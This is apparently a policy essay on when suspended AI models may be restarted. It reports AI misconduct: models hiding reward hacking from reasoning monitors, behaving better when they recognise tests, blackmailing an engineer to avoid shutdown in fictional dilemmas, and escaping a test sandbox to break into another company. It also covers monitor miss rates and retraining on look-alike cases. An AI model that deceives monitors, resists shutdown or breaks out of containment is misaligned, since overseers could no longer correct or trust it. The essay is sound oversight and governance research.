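*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarizes several methods for reducing negative flips. The most common is distillation, which trains the new model partly to imitate the old one's answers. Some researchers look for the best model whose negative flip rate stays within a set limit, which may be zero, although in practice they relax the limit into a form of distillation. Others combine several models, or keep the old model running and choose case by case between its answer and the new one's.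 These methods can help without eliminating negative flips. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff and colleagues, 2024) reported up to 40 percent fewer negative flips in an update from the language model Llama 1 to Llama 2.

These methods depend on the old version being worth imitating, but a developer who suspends a model has just withdrawn that version. The developer would have to copy the old model's answers everywhere except where the fault appears, which requires knowing the full extent of the fault. Keeping the old model running alongside the new one would put the faulty weights back into service.

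*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* describes a more conservative repair for models that answer questions about images. It leaves the answering model unchanged and adds only the option of declining to answer. The threshold for declining depends on how many originally correct answers it would withhold on a separate set of images. Such a repair can't introduce new wrong answers, though it can withhold correct ones. The classifier that Anthropic retrained for Claude Fable 5 is similar to this design, except that a flagged user got an answer from an older model.

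### Repairs that hide the symptom

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other models to check it for signs of misbehaviour. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI study from March 2025, showed that this can catch reward hacking far more effectively than monitoring only the model's actions. Developers may be tempted to also penalise the bad reasoning during training.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words connected with hacking became 61 percent rarer in the reasoning over the course of training. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was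 working. But features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the penalty made shortcuts somewhat more common and much harder to see. For every 1,000 at the start, there would have been 1,260 at the end, and the number of silent ones would have risen from 112 to about 459.

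This was a small run that produced no public model, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger runs. Google also did a similar run with the reasoning hidden from the scoring, and mentions of hacking stayed about the same throughout. That is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the silence about hacking, and Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

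*CoT Monitoring* had found much the same thing when OpenAI deliberately based part of a model's reward on a monitor's verdict. Light training pressure improved both the model's behaviour and its work, but under heavy pressure it kept hacking and learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning. A penalty like this can therefore seem to work in a short trial but fail in a long one.

NUMMI's managers faced a similar problem with andon pulls, which could become less frequent because quality had improved or because workers had stopped reporting faults. Checking an AI repair means looking for the fault in the finished work, such as code that passes its tests without solving the problem, and leaving the model's reasoning out of both the training reward and the count of faults.

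Even without such a penalty, models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that found nothing in the repaired version may therefore have had less reasoning to read than in the old one.

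### Training on cases like the test

Even a repair that passes fresh prompts of the same kind can fail in situations of another kind.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at Anthropic. The company had tested its Claude 4 models in fictional dilemmas. In each one, the model worked on its own with tools and could reach its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down, sabotaging a rival's research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22 percent of the tests.

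The researchers tried to repair the model by training it on dilemmas similar to those in the test. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the model behaved properly reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15 percent. When the model also explained its ethical reasons in the examples, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much of this training it fell to about 1 percent. The repair succeeded by the standard of the test, but training on such dilemmas did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits, which covered other kinds of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call the method risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

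Training on a quite different set, called "difficult advice", worked better. In this set, the user faces the ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on this set matched the best result on the test with a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model did better on the wider audit. Before training, the researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent instead of 1 percent.

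Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65 to 19 percent, although none of them dealt with blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reward-based training.

The cause of the behaviour helps explain why the broader repair worked. The researchers considered three explanations: some part of training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, it had spread from training on other skills, or the safety training had a gap. Further reward-based training made the behaviour rarer, which pointed to the gap. Nearly all of the safety training had been ordinary chat without tools, so training on blackmail scenarios would have covered only a small part of what was missing. In unfamiliar situations, the model seems to have fallen back on the AI characters in the text it had first learned from. Adding descriptions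 of tools to the chat exercises improved behaviour in the dilemmas, even though the tools were no use for the task.

The difference also appears in Anthropic's own products, though less clearly than in the experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the imitation dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike that training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap in misbehavior was due to the repair.

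In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Hubinger and colleagues (2025) found another repair that worked only in some settings. They taught a model to cheat on real coding exercises from Anthropic's training, and it then cooperated with malicious users and attempted sabotage. Standard safety training with chat prompts made it behave well in chat tests, but the misalignment persisted when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training helped, as did telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable. With that second method, the model still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to other bad behaviour.

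Repairs can generalise well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise repairs for ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The best repairs still worked on a test the agents had not trained against, in long audit conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, the faults had good public tests, and the agents aimed at several tests at once, which probably discouraged narrow solutions.

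Poor generalization is still common. Lindsey, who leads Anthropic's interpretability work, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic had published *Teaching Claude Why* seven months earlier, so the better methods had evidently not solved the problem.

The narrow approach is still sometimes appropriate. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, consider it sensible to train directly against a specific jailbreak. But someone has to judge whether the visible fault is the whole problem or a sign of a larger one, and the developer has a reason to conclude that it is the whole problem. A release authority can guard against this by withholding tests set in situations unlike the original failure, so that the developer can't train on them or use them to choose between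 repairs.

### Models that recognise a test

Keeping tests secret helps only if the model can't recognise them as tests. In 2025 Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) mentions work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised alignment tests and often worked out exactly what they were for.

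In a newer study, *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of the tests that developers now report for their leading models, along with transcripts from many kinds of real use. They calibrate the question they ask each model, because some models are more inclined than others to call anything a test. They conclude that leading models can often recognise an evaluation. Their method also scores how easy each test is to detect, so a release authority could use it to discard the most obvious ones.

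Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. OpenAI says this has already affected the results of alignment evaluations, citing its own model o3 as an example. In a 2025 study with the testing organisation Apollo Research, OpenAI trained o3 to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding what it had done. In tests unlike the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model often wrote that it was probably being tested, and further experiments showed that it took fewer covert actions when it believed this than when it did not. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

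A validation sample can be much less informative if the model recognises some of the tests. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. If it passes 299 tests, only about 30 of them show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. Those 30 rule out failure rates of 9.5 percent or more, whereas 299 unrecognised tests would rule out rates of 1 percent or more.

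Developers can't measure the problem just by counting how often a model mentions being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns a model's internal activity into a plain English description. A second model tries to reconstruct the activity from the description, which tests how much the description captured. Anthropic used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The tool's training doesn't ensure that the descriptions are true, so the researchers confirmed their case studies by other methods.

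One adjustment is to suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Staff found internal directions connected with recognising a test and steered the model away from them, and in some tests it then misbehaved more often. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses this example to show that such tools already have practical value. The score from the steered test is a better estimate of behaviour in use than the ordinary score, but it is imperfect because steering also disturbs the model in other ways, which may cause some of the extra misbehaviour.

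Testers can also build tests from real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue real conversations, which gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested than an invented blackmail plot does. This method suits common faults in chat. It is harder to use on an agent that works with files and websites, because the tester has to imitate those too, and the agent may notice the imitation.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

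The same problem has occurred in manufacturing. From 2008 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Nobody steers during a laboratory test because the car runs on rollers. When the software detected a test, it turned the emission controls fully on. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

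The agency would not have found this by testing more cars in the laboratory. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens, which emitted 5 to 35 times the limit.

The results came out in May 2014, and in December Volkswagen began recalling about 500,000 American cars for a software update that was supposed to solve the problem. California's Air Resources Board tested updated cars the following spring and found that they still polluted far too much. None of the company's technical explanations accounted for the results. The federal and state regulators told Volkswagen that they would not approve its 2016 diesels until it could explain the difference, and in September 2015 the company admitted what the software did. The regulators treated an unexplained gap between the test and the road as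 reason enough to withhold a certificate, so they didn't have to find the hidden code themselves.

That month the Environmental Protection Agency told car makers that it would also test under conditions a car could meet in normal use, but declined to say which. The European Union, which had been working on a road test before the scandal broke, has required new models to pass one since September 2017. Regulators accepted a looser limit in exchange for a test that was much harder to cheat. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, partly because the portable instruments used in the test are less exact.

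The comparison with AI works better for the remedy than for the fault. Volkswagen's engineers wrote code that detected the test, so investigators could find it and prosecutors could ask who had put it there. A model may learn in training to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, and there may be no single rule to delete. But an inspector who measures the model's behaviour in use doesn't need to know how that difference arose.

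For a deployed model, the equivalent of a road test would be a random sample of real conversations and tasks, scored for the same faults as the laboratory tests. A large gap between the fault rates in the sample and in the laboratory would be grounds for a hold until the developer explained it. The sampling would need rules to protect users' privacy. Preferably, an outside examiner would do the scoring, since Volkswagen was in a position to know its cars' road emissions and still cheated on the laboratory tests.

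A road test works less well for rare and serious dangers. A diesel car gives off exhaust on every trip, so a couple of hours of driving is enough to measure it. But few conversations with a model involve someone trying to make a weapon, and nobody would want to learn from real cases that the safeguards had failed. For those dangers, developers still depend on tests that a model can't easily recognise, and on safeguards that work even if the model behaves badly.

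### Which changes should void a certificate

Even a reliable test applies only to the version of the system that was tested. A chatbot's weights, system prompt, tools, safety classifier and stored memories about its users can all change separately, and some change daily. If every change voided the certificate, the developer would never finish testing, but if only new weights did, the developer could alter the product almost completely and keep the certificate. The experiments suggest treating these parts differently, whatever the law counts as a major change.

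| Change | What should lapse | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | The whole certificate | Full tests, including some the developer has not seen |
| New system prompt | Results on conduct, such as tone and refusals | A broad test with the new prompt in place |
| New version of an existing tool | Results for tasks that use it | Old cases run with both versions |
| Tool that permits new kinds of action | The whole certificate | Full tests with the tool available |
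| Stricter classifier | Results on usefulness | A count of harmless requests blocked |
| Looser classifier | Results on misuse | New attacks on the model and classifier together |
| New memories about a user | Nothing, if the tests covered similar ones | Not needed |
| Redesigned memory system | Results for long-term users | Tests with long histories |

New weights need the full set of tests because nobody can predict how far the effects of training will spread. A little training on wrong car advice led one model to suggest robbing a bank. Even a very small adjustment needs full testing, because the size of a change to the weights is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour.

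Changes to a prompt are harder to judge, because a harmful line can look as harmless as one that corrects the date. An old line about matching the tone of other posts helped to turn Grok antisemitic. A prompt takes minutes to change, so the test has to be quick as well, perhaps a few thousand varied conversations that a machine can score within an hour. In an emergency, a developer should be free to restrict a model before testing the change, provided it tests the change afterwards and does not treat it as the final repair. OpenAI's staff were right to change GPT-4o's prompt late on a Sunday night without waiting for a full evaluation.

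When a model's tools change, the main question is whether the change gives it new powers. A better search engine can make the model get some questions wrong that it used to get right, as *RAGFlip* showed, and running the old questions again will find many of these errors. Letting a chatbot send emails or run programs is a much larger change. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model to behave well in chat, but it was still misaligned as an agent, so its chat results would not have justified giving it tools.

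The direction of the change matters most for a classifier. A stricter classifier can annoy users and interrupt useful work, but it lets through no answer that the old one would have stopped. If the classifier is loosened, safety depends more on the underlying model, which may never have had to refuse such requests on its own. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier, the risk could change without any change to the weights. If a classifier sends flagged requests to a second model, that model also needs a valid certificate.

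The system's memory changes without any decision by the developer, as users tell it about their work, health and opinions. Nobody could certify each user's version separately, so the certificate has to cover a range of memories, much as the European road test covers a range of temperatures and altitudes. Testers would fill the memory with realistic histories, including long and troubled ones, and check whether the model still behaves acceptably. Testing only new accounts would provide no evidence of how the model behaves with someone who has confided in it for a year.

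The certificate should name the exact combination of parts that passed. Each change in the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users had looked good when OpenAI tested it alone, so a system that approved parts separately would have approved them all. The certificate should also expire, because rates of misbehaviour can drift while a model is in service, as OpenAI found with its own releases.

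## What rules and proposals require before restart

Most laws, company policies and proposals for suspending AI systems specify what triggers a stop and who may order it, but are vague about what evidence a restart requires and who decides whether that evidence is sufficient. A factory's procedure has to settle all four, as Nexteer's rules for its suppliers do.

These rules and proposals show what duties exist and what people have suggested, but not whether anyone complies or whether compliance makes a system safer. Some of the most important European duties won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

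### *Deployment Corrections*

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published an unusually detailed proposal well before the suspensions of 2025 and 2026. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts the routine that computer security teams follow for a break-in: prepare, monitor, act, recover. A deployment correction is a restriction that a developer puts on a model already in use because it has proved, or may prove, dangerous.

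In the narrowest corrections, the developer blocks people who have misused the model or limits access to approved users. The developer can also limit how often anyone uses the model, for example by capping prompts per hour. It can remove a function, by filtering out dangerous answers or limiting how far the model may act on its own, or it can forbid a use, such as running critical equipment. The last resort is shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to cutting the power to its computers or destroying its weights.

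A developer can combine these measures, and because a small restriction is less disruptive than a shutdown, the developer can impose one on weaker evidence. In one hypothetical case, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and users build agents that run a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. It raises the limit again several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding new ways to track misuse.

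O'Brien and colleagues want developers to set the triggers in advance. If someone used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen, for example, the developer would call an emergency meeting and move everyone except safety-critical customers to the previous generation of the model. Other triggers could be automatic. In another hypothetical case, the system cuts off most users' access once users mark more than 3 percent of answers as unsatisfactory. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the security team orders a full shutdown, as the response plan allows. A trigger based on user ratings would have missed the flattering GPT-4o update, because users in the A/B test seemed to like its answers.

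In their proposal, O'Brien and colleagues use the andon cord, which any worker on the line can pull, as an example of shared authority. Amazon has borrowed the idea for customer service, letting support staff withdraw a product from sale after reports of defects. The proposal doesn't recommend who should hold this authority at an AI company. It also leaves out the part of Toyota's arrangement that other car makers found hardest to copy, a team leader who is free to come within seconds.

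O'Brien and colleagues give a fuller account of why firms hesitate to stop a model. Withdrawing a model can break the products that customers have built on it, which damages the developer's reputation and sends customers to its rivals. A contract may not allow the withdrawal, or may guarantee a minimum level of service that puts pressure on the developer to restart too soon. A cautious company suffers this harm alone if its competitors keep their models running. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on them. O'Brien and colleagues fear that firms will be less willing to withdraw models that have become part of other people's work. The later cases of Fable 5 and the GPT-4o update don't show whether this is true, because each had been in use for less than a week.

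Some remedies are ordinary business arrangements. Contracts can permit emergency restrictions and exempt them from service guarantees. Developers could also pool their losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs, so that a company would lose less by deciding to stop.

The proposal calls for extensive testing before restart, preferably with outside auditors, as well as a search for the root cause and a check that the repair has not caused new faults. It recommends an "extremely high bar" for any model that has shown it could cause a catastrophe, but doesn't define the bar. It lists what a developer should have to show before re-deploying a model as a question for future research.

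A footnote describes a more complete restart procedure, from the Covid-19 vaccine trials of 2020. When a participant fell seriously ill, the company reported it to the regulator and an independent safety board, and either the company or the board could pause the trial. The board then investigated and recommended restarting, restarting slowly with more tests, or staying stopped. Regulators could accept the recommendation or ask for more information. AstraZeneca needed approval in five countries to continue one of its trials. The procedure was slow, but it made trials easy to stop and left the decision to restart to people who did not sell the vaccine.

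### Three lean practitioners on AI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models being tested on their hacking skills had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Planet Lean, a magazine about Toyota-style management, asked three practitioners what jidoka would have required, and they gave rather different answers in *When AI goes rogue, and what Jidoka teaches us* (Bernhard, Olivencia and Reke, 2026).

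Sandrine Olivencia, who writes about lean methods, focuses on stopping the system. Toyoda's loom stopped when the thread broke, rather than sounding an alarm and continuing to weave. For an AI agent, she would first write a standard for normal operation, including which systems the agent may use and what permissions it has. An independent monitor would then stop the agent as soon as it tried to leave its test environment or obtain a password. Engineers would find out why it had done so and improve the standard before the next run. This is a partial restart condition, because it includes no test of whether the improved standard is good enough.

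Fabrice Bernhard, chief technology officer of the software company Theodo, puts more weight on containment. He points out that biologists keep dangerous viruses behind several barriers, while OpenAI tested its models "just one small door away from the Internet". He also criticises AI companies for answering problems caused by AI with more AI, and would rather give the models to trusted people who can find and repair security flaws. Eivind Reke, of the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF Manufacturing, blames the industry's business model and suspects that frightening stories help sell its products. He recommends small experiments, which he says is how Toyota has approached new technology.

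The column offers only opinions, but the difference between Olivencia and Bernhard affects how one would build a safeguard. Olivencia's stop works only if the monitor notices the abnormality, and an agent's misconduct may be less obvious than a broken thread. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. The attacks were designed for the test, so everyday misconduct may be easier to catch, but a developer would still want Bernhard's barriers as a backup to the monitor.

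### Developers' own rules

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI adopted a rule that closely resembles the andon cord. An AI monitor reads what agents write as they reason and alerts staff if an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default that let the GPT-4o update launch. OpenAI believes its present system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Axios reports no equivalent condition for resuming the activity.

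Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set thresholds for dangerous abilities and the safeguards each one requires. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contained a restart rule. If a deployed model crossed a threshold and Anthropic could find no adequate safeguards, even temporary ones, the company would withdraw the model and offer a less capable one. The withdrawn model could return once it met the required standard. Anthropic wrote that standard and would itself have judged whether the model met it. The company has revised the policy several times since.

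The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had an internal safety group advise the company's leaders, who made the decision. Both frameworks dealt mainly with severe dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking, so a fault like GPT-4o's flattery would not have crossed their thresholds, however many people it affected.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of its severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It runs from level 0 (informational) to level 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating depends on four axes:

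- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher has kept secret gets zero.

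The scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the developer has no quick remedy, or if a narrow technique has produced one very dangerous result. This limit is sensible because a developer under commercial pressure would want to lower the level, though the developer could still give low scores on the axes.

The first axis, capability gain, matters most because if it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is at level 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a grave flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had led a model to find the flaw before any other tool could. The same answer would rate zero today because every security scanner detects it.

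This is a reasonable measure of the harm one jailbreak adds, but it also builds Anthropic's side of the Fable 5 argument into the scale. If, as Anthropic says, weaker models could do the same work, Amazon's jailbreak would rate at or near the bottom. The baseline also moves, so a jailbreak's level can fall because a rival has released a more capable model, even though nobody has fixed anything. A factory's specification could loosen in the same way if it were based on competitors' worst parts.

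The draft does not tie suspension or restart to any level of the scale. Developers and governments could agree to do so, for example by suspending a model at level 3 and restarting it only once every known jailbreak falls below level 2.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act imposes duties to stop, mainly on providers of systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used in hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, or as a safety component in certain regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes at once and inform the authorities.

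A national authority that finds a breach must require the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most, according to the European Commission's *Article 79* page. If the provider doesn't do enough, the authority can restrict the system or take it off the market. The measure counts as justified if neither the Commission nor another member state objects within three months.

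Most of this does not apply yet. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to begin. Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The procedure for national authorities has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, but most of the requirements an authority would check a high-risk system against have been postponed.

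According to Modulos, a company that sells compliance software, systems already on the market before the new dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly. This could discourage thorough repairs, because a provider that rebuilds a faulty part instead of patching the symptom may lose its exemption.

Neither article sets a test for lifting a withdrawal. The closest rule covers "substantial modification", which the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, analyses in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. The law then treats the modified system as a new one, which must pass another conformity assessment, the Act's version of re-certification.

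It is unclear whether a repair counts as substantial. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page refers to any change that "may affect" compliance, and a repair that ends a breach surely affects it. But the EU's general guide to product rules treats software repairs as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. A rollback to a version that has already passed assessment would presumably not need a new one.

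CERRE uses the example of a retailer that ranks job applicants with AI to show how hard it is to decide which changes are substantial. Using the tool to judge existing staff for promotion, with new data and a new function for analysing videos, would probably be a substantial change. It is less clear whether retraining on the past year's applications, lowering the score needed for the shortlist, or replacing the underlying model with a newer one would be. Much depends on how broadly the provider described future changes at the outset, so a provider can avoid later assessments by describing them broadly in the first. CERRE wants official guidance with examples of changes that are substantial and changes that are not. Its series of papers received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from fewer repeat assessments.

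The EU's product guide also lets a manufacturer skip tests of anything a modification has not affected. This makes sense for a machine when its engineer can identify the parts a repair affects, but after an AI system is retrained, it would let a developer skip the tests most likely to reveal unexpected changes.

The provider that wants to restart a system is often the first to decide whether it can. Under the text that preceded the July amendments, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance without an outside body, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. Certain biometric systems are the main exception. A national authority can step in later.

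The rules fit general-purpose models less well. A chatbot was never assessed for a single intended purpose, so there is no fixed baseline for judging a modification. The Act's treatment of staged rollouts is also unclear, because its exemption for research and testing doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a regulated route for such tests, but CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models. A developer that wanted to try a repaired model on 1 percent of its users might have to meet the full requirements first.

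The European Commission has the power to stop these models and may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one. Its AI Office can hold talks with the provider first. If the provider of a model that poses systemic risks promises to reduce them, the Commission may make the promises binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. It could therefore close a case on the basis of promises. Washington's talks over Fable 5 also combined test results with promises about later models, but in Europe the promises would be legally binding.

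### Updates approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets some conditions for releasing new software before anyone has written it. The maker of an AI-enabled medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release any update covered by it without a new application. In February 2020 the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps staff take ultrasound images of the heart, with such a plan.

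Suppose a company makes software that finds lung nodules on scans and wants to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. Its plan might require the new version to find 92 percent of the nodules in 1,000 fresh scans, and to do no worse than the old version on scans from existing machines. Hospitals keep the old version unless the update meets both limits. Like Philips' suppliers, the company can't relax the limits after seeing the results.

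These plans cover improvements that a maker can foresee, while a suspension usually follows an unexpected fault. An AI developer could still write the general part of a restart plan in advance, specifying the size of the fresh sample, which old cases to run again, who marks the answers and who signs the release. It could then add a test for the particular fault once someone has found it.

The AI Act has a similar exemption for high-risk systems that continue to learn in use, if the provider described the changes in the first assessment. CERRE gives an example of what such plans can miss. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery, and its score sets how readily a second system raises an alarm about the patient after surgery. The maker of the first system retrains it within an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The scores now mean something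 slightly different, so the second system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The first system's maker has met every condition in its plan, but no one has tested the two systems together.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for testing the most capable AI models before release. The National Security Agency runs classified tests, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The government may have up to 30 days with a model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

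The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the government used export controls, a separate power, to suspend Fable 5. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in early July it received permission for a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because any developer asked to cooperate now knows what may happen if it refuses. The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a critic of the president, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a commentator at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion in June.

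Just Security, an online law journal, countered that the order creates no licence and that the administration could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress. It expected the courts to block any attempt to do so. Both sides can be right, since a company may obey a request that it could have defeated in court. The Fable 5 dispute ended in negotiation, so it left the legal question open.

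The framework's secrecy matters more to a suspended developer than its label. The government finalised the framework in early August but declined to publish it. In June, Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, had already complained of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding what gets approved, PYMNTS reported. Secrecy is useful for test questions, but an unpublished pass mark mainly prevents outsiders from checking whether two companies had to meet the same standard.

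The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and wants Congress to grant that power with mandatory disclosure and court review. A bill introduced in July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after consulting two other senior officials, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). FindLaw reports that the triggers include a system that hides its abilities or evades a shutdown, ten or more deaths, and damage above $100 million. The thresholds for deaths and damage are clear, but they would permit a stop only after a disaster. A system's concealment of its abilities could trigger a stop earlier, but only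 if someone could detect it reliably.

### Stop criteria and restart criteria

| Document or practice | What triggers a stop | Who may order it | What must be shown before restart | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 2023 proposal | Thresholds set in advance | Staff named in the response plan, or an automatic rule | Extensive testing, with no pass mark | Left open, preferably with outside reviewers |
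| OpenAI's pause rule, 2026 | An alarm that staff can't dismiss in 30 minutes | Responders on duty | No published condition | No published rule |
| Anthropic's policy, 2024 version | A dangerous ability without adequate safeguards | Anthropic | That the required safeguards are in place | Anthropic |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | A breach of the Act | The provider or a national authority | Compliance, with a new assessment after a substantial modification | Often the provider, subject to later checks |
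| AI Act, general-purpose models | A breach of duties or a serious systemic risk | The European Commission | No fixed test; binding promises may be enough | The European Commission |
| FDA change control plan | Not a stop rule | Not applicable | The limits in the authorised plan | The maker, within the plan |
| US practice, 2026 | No published threshold | The Commerce Department, in the Fable 5 case | No published criteria | The Commerce Department, in the same case |

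Only the FDA's plans normally contain the kind of measurable limit that a quality engineer would recognise, and they govern planned updates.

Some vagueness is defensible, because nobody writing a rule today can know which fault will stop a model next year. Planners of the vaccine trials had the same difficulty, so they decided beforehand who would examine the evidence and which decisions those reviewers could make, and left the medical judgement until there was a patient to examine.

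### Copies that nobody can recall

All these rules assume that someone can still turn the model off. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models, whose weights anyone can download, because a developer can't enforce restrictions on them. Once people have copies, the developer can't roll them back, put a new classifier in front of them or find out who is using them. A legal recall could remove the official download, but every existing copy would keep working. The same would be true if someone stole a closed model's weights.

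Open weights can also undermine a hold on somebody else's model. In another invented case, people use a leaked model to write attacks that defeat a rival's filters. The rival can't withdraw the leaked model, so it has to withdraw its own.

Cloud companies could partly enforce a withdrawal by refusing to host the model, provided they knew what their customers were running. Serving a large model to many users takes more computing power than most organisations own, so most big deployments run in a few firms' data centres. The companies could not stop smaller users who run the model on their own machines. A developer could reduce the risk by offering a new model only through its own service for some months, while it can still be stopped, and then publishing the weights. This would reveal the common faults and some of the rarer ones, but not what people can do by retraining the weights.

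### When users depend on the model

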